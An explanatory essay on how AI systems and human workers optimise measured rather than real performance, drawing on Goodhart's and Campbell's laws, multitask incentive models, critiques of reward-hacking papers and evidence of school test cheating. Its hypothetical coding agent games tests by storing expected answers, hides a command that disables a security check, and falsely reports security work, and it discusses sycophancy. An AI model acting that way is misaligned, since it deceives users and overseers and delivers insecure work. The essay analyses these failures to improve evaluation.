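# Evaluator observability and the optimisation of measured performance in AI systems

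## What is the difference between measured and substantive performance?

Evaluator observability is the extent to which an evaluator can see and understand what a worker did and the results. Evaluators can reward only what they see, so a worker can get a better evaluation by improving the work as a whole or just the visible part. Economists have studied this problem in pay schemes, and public administration researchers have studied it in schools, hospitals and police forces. More recently, AI researchers have encountered it in training and testing AI systems. The same problem arises when regulators, customers and investors judge the companies that build those systems.

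A coding agent is an AI system that writes and edits software with little supervision. A user might ask one for a program to handle customer log-ins at an online shop, and supply fifty automated tests. Each test gives the program an input and compares the output with the right answer. The agent earns one point for every test its program passes. But the user wants a program that is also correct on untested inputs, that keeps intruders out, and that another programmer can still change in two years.

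The user is the *evaluator*, the person or system that judges the work and rewards, penalises or approves it accordingly. The test suite is the *grader*, which turns the output into a score. The *agent* is the person, company or AI system being judged. A fact about the work is *observable* if the evaluator sees it, so that it can affect the judgement. Whether test 31 passes is observable, but whether the program stores passwords in plain text is observable only if one of the fifty tests checks for it or the user reads the code. *Measured performance* is the agent's result on the evaluator's measure, such as 47 out of 50. *Substantive performance* is how well the agent does on everything the evaluator cares about, whether observable or not.

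Measured and substantive performance usually go together at first. Among programs that people write in the ordinary way, one that passes 47 tests is probably better than one that passes 20, which is why people write tests. The problem is *distortion*, the mismatch between what raises the measure and what raises substantive performance. A program can pass 47 tests in each of two suites, yet the easiest way to pass a 48th may be to repair a real fault in the program with one suite and to use a trick with the other.

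### How a score changes the agent

In reinforcement learning, the score is used to change the AI system itself. The agent attempts a task many times, and the attempts differ because the model picks each next word or command partly at random. A grader scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in above-average attempts more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable. In simple versions, each attempt is weighted in proportion to $r - b$, where $r$ is its score and $b$ is the average score on that task. Suppose the coding agent makes eight attempts, of which six pass 40 tests and two pass 48. The average is 42, so the two better attempts each get a weight of +6 and the other six each get −2. The calculation uses nothing else about the attempts, so training strengthens whatever produced the extra eight passes, whether that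 was careful debugging or looking up the expected answers in the test file.

Many tasks have no test suite because nobody can write an automatic check for qualities such as helpfulness. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human judgement instead. People compare two outputs for the same request and pick the better one. Developers usually use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores each output. They commonly fit it so that the probability of a judge preferring output A to output B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores. A one-point lead then means about a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Developers train the original model against these scores, usually with a penalty for drifting far from its earlier behaviour. The training signal can differ from what people care about for two reasons. The judges choose by what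 they notice in the time they have, and the reward model predicts their choices imperfectly. If judges regularly prefer a confident wrong answer because they cannot spot the error, even a perfectly fitted reward model gives that answer the higher score.

Scores also influence the people who build the models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and developers use the results to choose between training methods, decide whether a version is ready for release and advertise it afterwards. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a 2026 article by Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes whole development pipelines organised around standard tests and safety audits, ending with regulators who want definite thresholds. A benchmark that a company runs once on a finished model changes no parameters, and acts instead through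 people, who use the scores to decide what to keep. The article's claim that benchmarks become direct inputs to the reward function that a model optimises is therefore too strong as a general statement. It fits cases where developers train on benchmark-like tasks, and something close to it happens when test questions leak into the training data, as OpenAI disclosed for several benchmarks in its GPT-4 technical report.

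That slower route can still change an organisation a great deal. The management paper *Metrics* describes how managers who do well on the measured items win promotion and ask their staff for decisions that improve the numbers (often they need not ask), and how the firm becomes good at producing whatever it measures. By then the people who know how to maximise the old numbers are afraid to change course.

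### Error, neglect, gaming and deception

A high score on a poor program can come about in several ways, and people often run them together.

Random measurement error is the least harmful cause of a gap between measured and substantive performance. Suppose one of the fifty tests depends on network speed and gives the wrong result one time in ten, whatever the program does. The score varies between runs, but the error doesn't favour any kind of program and averages out over repeated runs.

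A measure stays accurate when the qualities it leaves out are neglected. The program passes all fifty tests, but none of them covers how it stores passwords, so improving password storage earns nothing while fixing a failing test earns a point. The economics of incentives has a formal account of how effort then moves from the unrewarded task to the rewarded one.

Gaming means raising measured performance without raising substantive performance. For example, the agent might write code that recognises the fifty test inputs and returns a stored answer for each, but fails for real customers. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an AI system games the signal used to train or score it.

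Deception involves giving the evaluator a false belief and, in the ordinary sense of the word, intending to do so. For example, an agent might report that its program checks every new password against a list of stolen ones when it doesn't, and the user approves the work because of the report. An agent can also game an evaluation without deception. If it passes the tests by storing the answers in a table under a comment reading "expected test outputs", it is gaming them but not deceiving anyone who opens the file.

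Error, neglect and gaming can all occur without any intent to mislead. Neglect can result from what management research calls *surrogation*, the tendency to treat a metric as if it were the goal it stands for. According to *When Performance Goals Backfire* (2019), an advice article for managers in Government Executive, the mere presence of a metric causes some surrogation, even when no pay is attached. *Perversity in public service performance measurement* (2005) draws on British experience and tries to explain why measurement produces dysfunctional results even among well-intentioned people.

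A model can game a measure without intending to, although the word "gaming" suggests a schemer. If one of the eight attempts happens to use the stored answers and the score goes up, training makes the trick more likely next time, and repetition strengthens the tendency. Whether an AI system can intend anything is disputed, but much of what goes wrong under a partial measure can be explained without settling that question. A gap between score and quality is therefore not, by itself, evidence of an intent to mislead.

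### Hidden, too long to read, or not understood

Evaluators miss things for different reasons, and what would help depends on the reason. The fact may be hidden, as when a coding agent runs a command that switches off a security check and the log shown to the user omits that command. The fact may be visible but buried in more material than the user has time to read, as when the agent changes 12,000 lines, the fault is on line 9,310, and the user has an hour. Or the user may read the faulty lines without recognising the problem. For example, four lines of code might compare passwords one character at a time, so that the response time reveals how many characters a guesser has right. A user who has never heard of that kind of attack will see nothing wrong with the code.

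A fuller log solves the problem of the hidden command, but it doesn't help with the password comparison and may make the 12,000 lines harder to review by adding to them. More time or a reliable summary helps with the 12,000 lines. The password comparison requires a more expert evaluator, or expert help for the current one. Evaluator observability therefore has to include what the evaluator can understand as well as what they can see.

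### The history of the idea

Criticism of performance measures predates Goodhart's law and Campbell's law. In a 1938 book on city services, Clarence Ridley and Herbert Simon concluded that quantitative measures were mostly inappropriate for such services. As the Economic Policy Institute's *Holding accountability to account* recounts, they reasoned that public services have several purposes, which are hard to define and harder to weigh against one another, and that nobody could separate the effects of an agency's effort from those of the conditions it worked under.

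V. F. Ridgway's 1956 article, *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, is an early and widely cited statement of the problem, though not the first. Joseph Berliner's study of Soviet business administration had appeared in the same journal earlier that year, and later reviews group Ridgway with Robert Merton (1940) and Chris Argyris (1952). Ridgway wrote that quantitative measures of performance "are tools, and are undoubtedly useful", in a passage quoted in Ness Labs' *The fallacy of “what gets measured gets managed”*, but he objected to their "indiscriminate use and undue confidence" in them. In the accounting professor James R. Martin's summary of Ridgway's cases, employment officers whose superiors counted interviews rushed them and placed very few applicants. Investigators with a quota of eight cases a month picked easy ones towards the end of the month and left urgent,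 difficult ones waiting. Managers trying to set monthly production records put off repairs.

These are mostly cases of neglect, and Ridgway did not think that adding measures would fix it. With several measures, each worker has to guess how much of one to give up for another. A weighted composite sets those trade-offs for them, but when the US Air Force used one, it led to conflicts over roles and values, lower morale and antagonism between crews. He also observed that people treat even a measure introduced purely for information as a sign of which parts of the job count, an early version of the point about surrogation.

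Steven Kerr's 1975 article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* gave this problem its catchphrase. In one of his examples, universities hope for good teaching but reward publications. A user who hopes for a maintainable program but rewards passed tests is in the same position. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a seemingly inconsistent reward can be a sensible way to do so. Not every mismatch is a mistake, then, but even a sensible one can harm the people who were hoping for B.

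In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the psychologist Donald Campbell stated two laws about measurement. The more heavily people rely on a numerical indicator to make social decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to damage the activity it was supposed to track. The indicator becomes a less reliable measure of the work, and the work itself may also get worse.

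In Campbell's police example, officers could distort both the measure and the work it was meant to track. Some American police departments came under pressure over clearance rates, the share of crimes solved. Officers could make the rate inaccurate by leaving complaints unrecorded until they had solved them. They could also undermine justice itself by offering a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. Campbell called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal" and said his laws held "at least for the U.S. scene", though he found similar distortions in studies of Soviet factories.

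The remark by Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, is the most famous of these and, in its original form, the narrowest. In his later account, *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he explains that central banks began targeting the money supply in the early 1970s to control inflation. Each chose the measure of money that had shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. An oil shock and a property crash made some weakening likely, but the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen.

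At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart offered "Goodhart's Law", which holds that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" under pressure applied for the purpose of control. Goodhart (2006) still used the same words three decades later. He had meant the line as a joke, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Luck explains part of what he saw, since the measure with the best record to date has usually been lucky as well as good. Losing that luck would bring the chosen measure back to the average, but would not make it worse than all the others.

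Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law is about genuine correlations, not spurious ones, and that these depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected. The coding agent fits this reading well. Passed tests correlate with good programs when programmers write for users and run the tests afterwards as a check. Rewarding passed tests ends that arrangement and removes whatever part of the correlation depended on it.

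The most quoted version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audit in British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She gave the example of the upper-second-class degree, from which examiners learn less about individual students the more everyone expects to get one. This information could be lost even if every student were learning more. *The Tyranny of Transparency* (Strathern, 2000) makes a stronger criticism, that audits seem to test the performance of academics while everyone knows that they test how amenable academics are to audit.

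Strathern's sentence is broader than Goodhart's because it covers any measure, not just statistical regularities, and it is stronger because it drops his "tend to". Later writers have added a motive. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco credit Goodhart in 1975 with observing that actors who know how they are being assessed start to optimise for the metric, but his 1975 sentence does not mention actors. Goodhart later accepted that reading and extended it. People change their behaviour to meet a target, and the authority that set the target often has reason to overlook manipulation because it also wants to claim a success. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, note how broadly the phrase is now used and distinguish several mechanisms it covers.

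The choice of wording affects what would count as evidence. A single target that remained a good measure for years would refute Strathern's sentence as written. It would not refute Goodhart's, because he wrote "tend to". Campbell wrote "the more", so judging his version against this case would require knowing how much had depended on the measure.

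## When does rewarding visible results draw effort away from unseen ones?

Ridgway's employment officers rushed their interviews because their superiors counted interviews. Yet many people whose pay depends on results do good work. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, mentions a windscreen-fitting firm that switched from salaries to piece rates. Output rose, partly because the fitters worked harder and partly because the scheme selected for workers who did well under it. Finding work for the unemployed is a broader job than fitting windscreens and harder to check, and economists have worked out how far that difference matters.

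### The multitask model

The standard account is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Most earlier models treated a job as a single task, so pay affected only how hard the agent worked. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the agent several tasks, so pay also affected how the agent divided attention among them. One example is the American dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to drill the basic skills tested.

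In the model, the agent chooses how much effort $t_1, t_2, \dots$ to put into each task. Effort costs the agent $C(t)$ and brings the evaluator a benefit $B(t)$. The evaluator may never observe this benefit, but does see a set of signals, in the simplest case the effort on each task plus random noise. The evaluator pays a fixed sum plus a rate $\alpha_i$ for each unit of signal $i$. The agent raises its effort on each task until the last unit costs as much as it earns. Knowing this, the evaluator picks the rates that maximise the benefit minus the agent's costs, which include the risk of losing pay because of noise.

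Suppose there are two tasks and the evaluator gets no signal at all about task 2. If the agent does some of both, the best rate for task 1 is

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the benefits of one more unit of effort on each task, and $C_{12}$ is how much an extra unit of one task adds to the cost of the next unit of the other. The terms $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ are how fast each task gets harder as the agent does more of it, $r$ is the agent's dislike of risk, and $\sigma_1^2$ is the noise in the signal. The denominator reduces the rate only when the signal is noisy.

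Each extra unit of task 1 displaces $C_{12}/C_{22}$ units of task 2, so the numerator is the benefit of the visible work minus the benefit of the hidden work it displaces. If the displaced work is worth more, the formula gives a negative rate. But an agent can usually lower its own score without effort, and a negative rate would reward it for doing so, so the best rate in practice is zero. This holds even if the signal for task 1 is perfectly accurate.

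### A worked example

Take the coding agent from the log-in program. Let $e_1$ be its effort on passing tests and $e_2$ its effort on security, which the tests don't cover. It chooses both to maximise

$$(b+m)e_1 + m e_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(e_1^2 + e_2^2) - c\,e_1 e_2$$

The user gives the agent a reward of $b$ for each unit of test work. The agent's own concern for the work is $m$, which for a person might be professional pride and for an AI system the habits left by earlier training. We set $m = 1$. The number $c$ measures how the tasks interact. If it is positive, work on one makes the other harder, as when both draw on the same limited time. If it is negative, work on one makes the other easier, as when tidy code is easier to debug and to secure. The value to the user is $e_1 + 3e_2$, so security work is worth three times as much as test work.

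Setting the marginal gain from each kind of effort to zero gives $e_1 + c e_2 = b + m$ and $e_2 + c e_1 = m$. Solving these equations produces the table below, where each cell lists test work, security work and the value to the user.

| Reward $b$ | Tasks compete ($c = 0.5$) | No interaction ($c = 0$) | Tasks help each other ($c = -0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67, 0.67; value 2.67 | 1, 1; value 4 | 2, 2; value 8 |
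| 0.5 | 1.33, 0.33; value 2.33 | 1.5, 1; value 4.5 | 2.67, 2.33; value 9.67 |
| 1 | 2, 0; value 2 | 2, 1; value 5 | 3.33, 2.67; value 11.33 |

When testing and security work compete, the reward triples the measure and cuts the value by a quarter. When they don't interact, security work stays the same and the user gains the extra test work. When they help each other, rewarding tests also produces more security work, even though the user neither sees nor rewards it.

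Competition between the tasks doesn't by itself make the reward harmful. At $c = 0.2$, raising $b$ from 0 to 1 still reduces security work from 0.83 to 0.63, but the value rises from 3.33 to 3.75 because the extra test work outweighs the loss. With these parameter values, the reward does harm only if $c$ is above one third, where the numerator in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula turns negative.

Whether a reward draws effort away also depends on the agent's own concern. An agent with $m = 0$ does no security work even without a reward, so the reward has nothing to draw away and any test work it produces is a gain. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that models with one task could ignore unpaid effort because it made no difference to the best contract. With several tasks, unpaid effort can change the best contract a great deal.

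For a reward on visible results to reduce substantive performance, then, all of these have to be true:

1. Something the evaluator values has no effect on the reward.
2. The agent would do some of that work anyway, out of concern, habit or willingness to follow instructions.
3. The agent responds to the reward.
4. More work on the rewarded task makes the other work more costly to the agent.
5. The lost work is worth more than the extra visible work.

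Only the first four are needed for effort to shift. The fifth makes the shift a loss, and it can stop holding as the reward grows. In the example, security work reaches zero at $b = 1$ and can't fall further, while test work keeps rising. At $b = 2$ the agent does 3 units of test work and the value is 3, more than it was with no reward. The value recovers because the formula lets enough test work compensate for having no security, which may not be realistic for a shop whose customers' passwords have leaked.

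In Holmstrom and Milgrom's best-known result, a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. The job is worth nothing to the homeowner without some careful work, however punctual the builder is. The builder minds how much total effort the job takes, but not how it is divided, and is happy to work up to some point without a bonus. Under these assumptions, any bonus for punctuality moves all the builder's attention to punctuality. The best contract therefore pays a fixed wage, and the builder divides the effort as the homeowner asks. This result holds whether or not the builder dislikes risk.

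Holmstrom and Milgrom also found some support for their theory in how firms pay people. Fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their outlets and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of sales revenue after royalties, but the managers of company-owned outlets typically had no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee owns the outlet's long-term value and so has a reason to look after it, whereas a manager with a large sales bonus might run it down. In the electronics industry, difficulty in measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own salespeople or used independent agents. These patterns fit the theory, but they come from comparing firms that chose their own arrangements. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a rival explanation for the missing punctuality bonus, that homeowners often change the design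 halfway through.

If agents' unpaid concern for hidden work protects it, an evaluator might look for agents with more of that concern. Chaigneau (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, models firms that choose managers as well as their pay, and finds that they do best with managers whose preferences lean towards the goals the firm measures badly. The firm can then reward the well-measured goals strongly without losing the others. For firms that measure some goals better than others, Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, also reject the usual advice to appoint managers who share investors' preferences. In the worked example, doubling only the agent's concern for security leads it to do 1.33 units of each kind of work at $b = 1$, which raises the value from 2 to 5.33. The reward still lowers the value, but from 6, which is much higher than the original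 agent's starting point.

### What makes a good measure

In the coding example, only one of the two tasks counts towards the score, but most measures respond to everything the agent does to some extent, in the wrong proportions. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that pay based on anything other than the evaluator's real objective will generally fail to produce the ideal effort, even if the agent doesn't mind risk. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, described performance measures by how distorted they are and how much risk they put on the agent.

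Gibbons sets out this later model with two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$. The agent's true contribution is $y = f_1 a_1 + f_2 a_2$ plus noise, and its measured performance is $p = g_1 a_1 + g_2 a_2$ plus separate noise. The agent receives $b$ for each unit of $p$ and bears a cost of $\tfrac{1}{2}a_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}a_2^2$, so it chooses $a_1 = b g_1$ and $a_2 = b g_2$. The measure alone therefore fixes the proportions of the two actions, and a larger bonus only produces more of the same mixture. The best bonus is

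$$b^* = \frac{|f|}{|g|}\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the arrows $(f_1, f_2)$ and $(g_1, g_2)$. If they point the same way, a reward for the measure is as good as a reward for the contribution itself. If they are at right angles, it achieves nothing.

For the coding agent, $f = (1, 3)$. A test suite that ignores security has $g = (1, 0)$, about 72 degrees away. With the best bonus, the contribution minus the agent's costs is 0.5, compared with 5 under ideal incentives. If the user adds a security scan so that the score responds equally to both kinds of work, the angle falls to about 27 degrees and the best achievable result rises to 4. *Formal Measures in Informal Management* (Gibbons and Kaplan, 2015) treats this as a choice about whether to pay for a measure with a smaller angle. Here the scan would be worth buying at any price below 3.5.

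Neither action in this model makes the other harder, so the loss comes entirely from the agent doing the wrong mixture of work. A measure can therefore waste most of an agent's potential without drawing effort away from anything. The model covers neglect, where the agent ignores something valuable because $f_2$ is positive but $g_2$ is zero. It also covers gaming, where $f_2$ is zero and $g_2$ is positive, so the agent can score by doing something worthless, such as storing the answers to the tests.

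Baker's model also implies that a measure can correlate well with what people care about and still be a poor basis for rewards, because the same outside events can affect both. Gibbons gives the example of a division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price, which both rise and fall with the business cycle. Earnings reflect only short-run actions, so a manager whose bonus depends on them has no reason to invest for the long run. Similarly, if test scores and expert judgements of code agree mainly because both are high on easy assignments and low on hard ones, their agreement is little evidence of what an agent will do to gain the next point. Finding that out would require changing the program in a particular way and checking whether both ratings moved.

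### Measures that reward work they can't see

An evaluator can sometimes encourage the right kind of effort without seeing it. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, study an evaluator who sees only certain features of an agent, such as a student's test and homework marks, and combines them into a score. The student can study, cheat in the test or copy the homework, and the evaluator can't tell which the student did.

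Suppose an hour of study adds 6 marks to a student's test and 6 to their homework, while an hour of cheating adds 10 to the test alone and an hour of copying adds 10 to the homework alone. If only the test counts, the student gains more by cheating than by studying. If both count equally, an hour of study adds 12 marks and an hour of either trick adds 10, so the student studies. Counting homework helps even though it is as easy to game as the test, because study improves both marks and each trick improves only one. If study added only 4 marks to each, no weighting of the two would make it the best choice.

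In general, the evaluator can induce a pattern of effort if the agent has no way to get features at least as good with less total effort. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if any scoring rule under which better features never lower the score can induce the pattern, then a simple weighted sum of the features can too. In the log-in program example, the user therefore needs a set of checks that careful engineering satisfies with less effort than any collection of tricks, and needn't observe the engineering directly. Whether such checks exist depends on which tricks the agent knows, and a more capable agent may know more of them.

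*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) reaches a much worse result because its model lets the agent do active damage. In the model, a person values several attributes of the world but gives an AI system an objective that includes only some of them. The attributes draw on shared resources, so the system can increase one by reducing another. Security effort in the worked example stopped at zero, but here an omitted attribute can keep falling below its starting level, as if the coding agent could speed up its program by removing one existing safeguard after another.

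They identify the conditions under which optimising any such incomplete objective for long enough makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. Roughly, gains in the attributes the objective mentions must eventually stop making up for losses in the others, and the omitted attributes must have no lower limit, or none that protects the person. The result assumes unlimited optimisation in a world where everything trades off, which is a demanding assumption for a system writing a log-in page. It is therefore a better guide to the harm an omission can do than to the harm it usually does. In the model, the person does better if the system has to leave the omitted attributes alone, or if the person can keep revising the objective during the work.

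### Does the argument prove that AI systems will always game their evaluators?

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model to AI and conclude that reward hacking is a "structural equilibrium" that holds whatever training method a developer uses. Their definition of reward hacking covers neglect as well as gaming.

Their argument rests on five axioms, which they think no alignment researcher should deny. The first four are that quality has several dimensions, the evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does, the agent responds to the evaluation, and the agent's resources are finite. The fifth is that when an agent has several tools, pairs of tools create new dimensions of quality, such as whether the agent passes the right output from one tool to the other.

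They then add a description of the agent's behaviour. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among $N$ qualities, of which the evaluation covers $K$. The user gives quality $i$ a true weight $w_i$, and the agent acts as if the weight were

$$\tilde{w}_i = \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i \ \text{ if covered}, \qquad \tilde{w}_i = (1-\lambda) w_i \ \text{ if not}$$

where $r_i$ is the weight in the evaluation and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. The rest, $1-\lambda$, plays the part that the agent's own concern $m$ played in the worked example.

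According to Proposition 1, such an agent puts too little effort into the uncovered qualities and delivers less total value than the ideal. The uncovered qualities have the lowest weight relative to their true weights, so with a fixed budget, effort moves from them to the others. The proof works if the evaluation covers at least one quality and leaves out at least one.

The proposition establishes that there is a loss, but not how large it is. Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, $\lambda = 0.5$, and the evaluation covers only one of them, at its correct weight. The agent then puts 80 per cent of its effort into the covered quality instead of 50, and the total value is about 5 per cent below the ideal. This satisfies the proposition, but few users would call it a failure of the evaluation.

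The comparison with the ideal also assumes that an agent ignoring its evaluation entirely ($\lambda = 0$) would behave perfectly, since the user's own weights are the only other influence on it. Evaluation can therefore never improve the agent's behaviour in this model. Developers train AI systems on evaluations because systems without that training don't do what users want. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model can represent this benefit because it allows the agent's unrewarded effort to be too low or go to the wrong tasks.

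#### The distortion index

Wang and Huang's most practical proposal is a distortion index, $D_i = \tilde{w}_i / w_i$, which a developer could calculate for each quality before releasing a system. They suggest the index explains sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When judges miss mistakes that please users, the reward model overweights user satisfaction relative to accuracy, so satisfaction gets a high index.

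The index is useful for finding the qualities that an evaluation overweights most, but it predicts less than the paper claims. One corollary is that a higher index means more effort. This is true only if the qualities matter equally, since an agent may still put most of its effort into a very important quality with a modest index. Another is that a covered quality with an index above 1 always gets more effort than it should, but this may not hold when the budget is fixed. For example, if three equally important qualities have indices of 1.1, 10 and 0.5, with the same square-root relationship between effort and quality, each should ideally get a third of the effort. Instead, the quality with an index of 1.1 gets about 1 per cent, and nearly all the rest goes to the one with an index of 10.

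The weight that a reward model gives to accuracy is also hard to measure. Wang and Huang observe that developers can differentiate a reward model, meaning that they can calculate how its score changes with its input. But the input is text, and accuracy isn't a separate variable in it. To find the weight on accuracy, someone has to write answers that differ in accuracy and little else. They also have to think of testing for accuracy, and the qualities that a developer has overlooked are the ones most likely to go untested.

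#### Can a single score cover everything?

Wang and Huang argue that having one evaluator judge the whole piece of work would not solve the problem, because an overall mark provides only one dimension of feedback, however complex the evaluator. In their terms $K = 1$, which is the narrowest evaluation possible.

This answer is mistaken because a single figure in an evaluation can reflect several qualities. Suppose the user could score the log-in program by its true value, $e_1 + 3e_2$, which is one number. Rewarding the agent for this score at a rate of 0.5, with $m = 1$ and $c = 0.5$ as before, leads to 0.33 units of test work and 2.33 of security work. The value rises from 2.67 to 7.33, whereas rewarding test work alone at the same rate reduced it to 2.33. A single score that gives every quality its correct weight causes no distortion, and in Wang and Huang's own equations, setting $r_i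 = w_i$ for every quality produces the ideal allocation.

If an agent's single score is correct, the direction that raises it fastest is also the one in which value rises fastest, and small moves at right angles to that direction leave the total value unchanged. This weakens the objection that an agent with a single score can improve in only one direction, leaving all the others uncontrolled. However, a single score doesn't show the agent which part of the work was poor, so learning from it may take longer.

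The confusion affects the main result too, because $K$ has two meanings in the paper. In the axiom, it is the number of dimensions in the evaluation signal, and it is hard to deny that this is smaller than the number of qualities. In the proof, it is the number of qualities that earn any reward. An overall mark that responds correctly to every quality satisfies the axiom, but the proposition doesn't apply to it. So the first four axioms don't by themselves make distortion inevitable. The proof also needs the premise that some quality has no effect on the score, or at least the wrong effect. That premise is very plausible for real graders, which can't respond to a flaw they can't detect, but it is a claim about particular evaluators and tasks and needs checking case by case.

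#### More tools, less coverage

In Proposition 2, Wang and Huang assume that for an agent with $T$ tools, a constant fraction of the $T(T-1)/2$ pairs of tools create a new quality to check. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities covered falls towards zero. Suppose that each tool has one quality of its own, a fifth of pairs add another, and the developer can run two checks per tool. Ten tools then create 19 qualities, and 20 checks cover them all. A hundred tools create 1,090 qualities for 200 checks, and a thousand create about 100,900 for 2,000.

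The counting is correct if the fraction is constant. Wang and Huang defend this assumption by saying that tools with no interactions would give an agent no advantage. But tools can interact without the fraction staying constant. If each new tool interacted with five others, the number of interactions would grow in proportion to the number of tools, and so could the number of checks. The count also treats every interaction as equally important.

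They then cite Proposition 1 to conclude that distortion must grow as coverage falls, but the proposition doesn't show this. The earlier example can be extended to 100 equally valuable qualities, still with $\lambda = 0.5$ and a reward weight of 1 on each covered quality. With a third of them covered, the agent delivers about 6 per cent less than the ideal. With only one covered, the loss is about half a per cent, because a single small reward can't pull much effort away from 99 other qualities. If that one quality carried a reward weight of 100, the loss would be about 80 per cent of the achievable value. Low coverage is therefore dangerous when strong rewards depend on the few covered qualities, which Holmstrom and Milgrom had already given as a reason for weaker incentives.

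Wang and Huang report no experiments, but they propose a good one, in which a researcher gives the same model larger and larger sets of tools and tracks its performance on qualities the evaluation doesn't measure.

Wang and Huang label two further claims as conjectures. The first is that an agent below some level of capability puts all its resources into the work, while an agent above that level uses some of them to make its output harder to evaluate. The second is that users may be worse off with an agent just above the threshold than with a weaker one. Both depend on the extra assumption that evaluation covers less as agents become more capable. Holmstrom and Milgrom had already noted that agents may waste resources on manipulating a measure, and that the evaluator should then set the reward to balance this waste against the real work the reward encourages. The conjectures add a sudden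 change as capability grows, but Wang and Huang acknowledge that their argument for this threshold is incomplete.

### The cost of checking

A simpler reason to expect lower coverage is that checking takes people's time. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result stays high because it takes human time and feedback is slow. They call the difference between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to verify the *measurability gap*. In their view, it explains why chat, images and short pieces of code were the first widely used products, since a person can check these in seconds. They expect the gap to widen and companies to deploy unverified work anyway, because each company keeps the gains while others share the risk.

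The forecast depends on verification staying expensive. Catalini and colleagues consider using AI to check AI, but warn that systems with the same blind spots would create false confidence. How often checkers and agents share blind spots is an empirical question, and may differ between a mathematical proof, which a program can check line by line, and a business plan.

A wide measurability gap leaves more qualities outside the evaluator's view, but whether this leads to distortion still depends on the conditions in the multitask model. A log-in program whose security is impractical to check may still be secure if the careful work that passes the tests also fixes the vulnerabilities. It is less likely to be secure if the agent has limited time and each security check takes time that it could spend on another test.

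## What happened when schools, hospitals and carmakers were judged by numbers?

In the multitask model, people rewarded for visible results may neglect everything else. Under real performance measures, people have done this, but they have also altered records, chosen easier cases and behaved well only while being tested. This is difficult to prove because the official figures are themselves in doubt. The best studies compare those figures with something the people being judged didn't control, such as results from a second exam or what happened to patients who were never operated on.

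### Altered records

In 1996 Chicago's public schools began attaching consequences to the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam in reading and maths. A school went on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of its pupils reached the national norm in reading. If it failed to improve, the district could close it and dismiss or reassign the staff. Pupils in some grades also had to reach a minimum score to move up to the next grade. After each exam, school staff "cleaned" the answer sheets, rubbing out stray marks and darkening faint ones, before sending them to the central office.

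In *Rotten Apples*, the economists Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for school staff who had corrected pupils' test answers or supplied them in some other way. They had the answers from more than 40,000 classes in the third to seventh grades between 1993 and 2000. They didn't have the answer sheets, so they couldn't check for rubbed-out answers.

Their method combines two signs of cheating. Pupils learn nothing when a teacher corrects their answers, so the class's results should jump in one year and fall back in the next. Let $g_t$ be the class's rank for gains this year, from 0 to 1, and $g_{t+1}$ the rank of the same pupils' gains a year later. Jacob and Levitt calculated

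$$g_t^2 + (1-g_{t+1})^2$$

A class that ranks at 0.95 and then at 0.10 scores 1.71, while one that falls only to 0.60, as a class with a good teacher might, scores 1.06.

The other sign is an odd pattern of answers. Jacob and Levitt looked for blocks of identical answers to consecutive questions, and for classes whose answers were more alike than the pupils' backgrounds and other test results would predict. They also checked whether the similarity was concentrated in a few questions, and whether pupils got hard questions right while missing easy ones.

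Odd answers and a jump in scores followed by a fall can each have an innocent cause, but the two rarely occur together in most classes. Jumps followed by falls suddenly become much more common among the classes with the oddest answers, and Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating. As an invented example, if 6 per cent of these classes would normally show a jump and fall but 26 per cent do, about 20 per cent of them probably cheated. They used this method to estimate that serious cheating took place in 4 to 5 per cent of classes each year.

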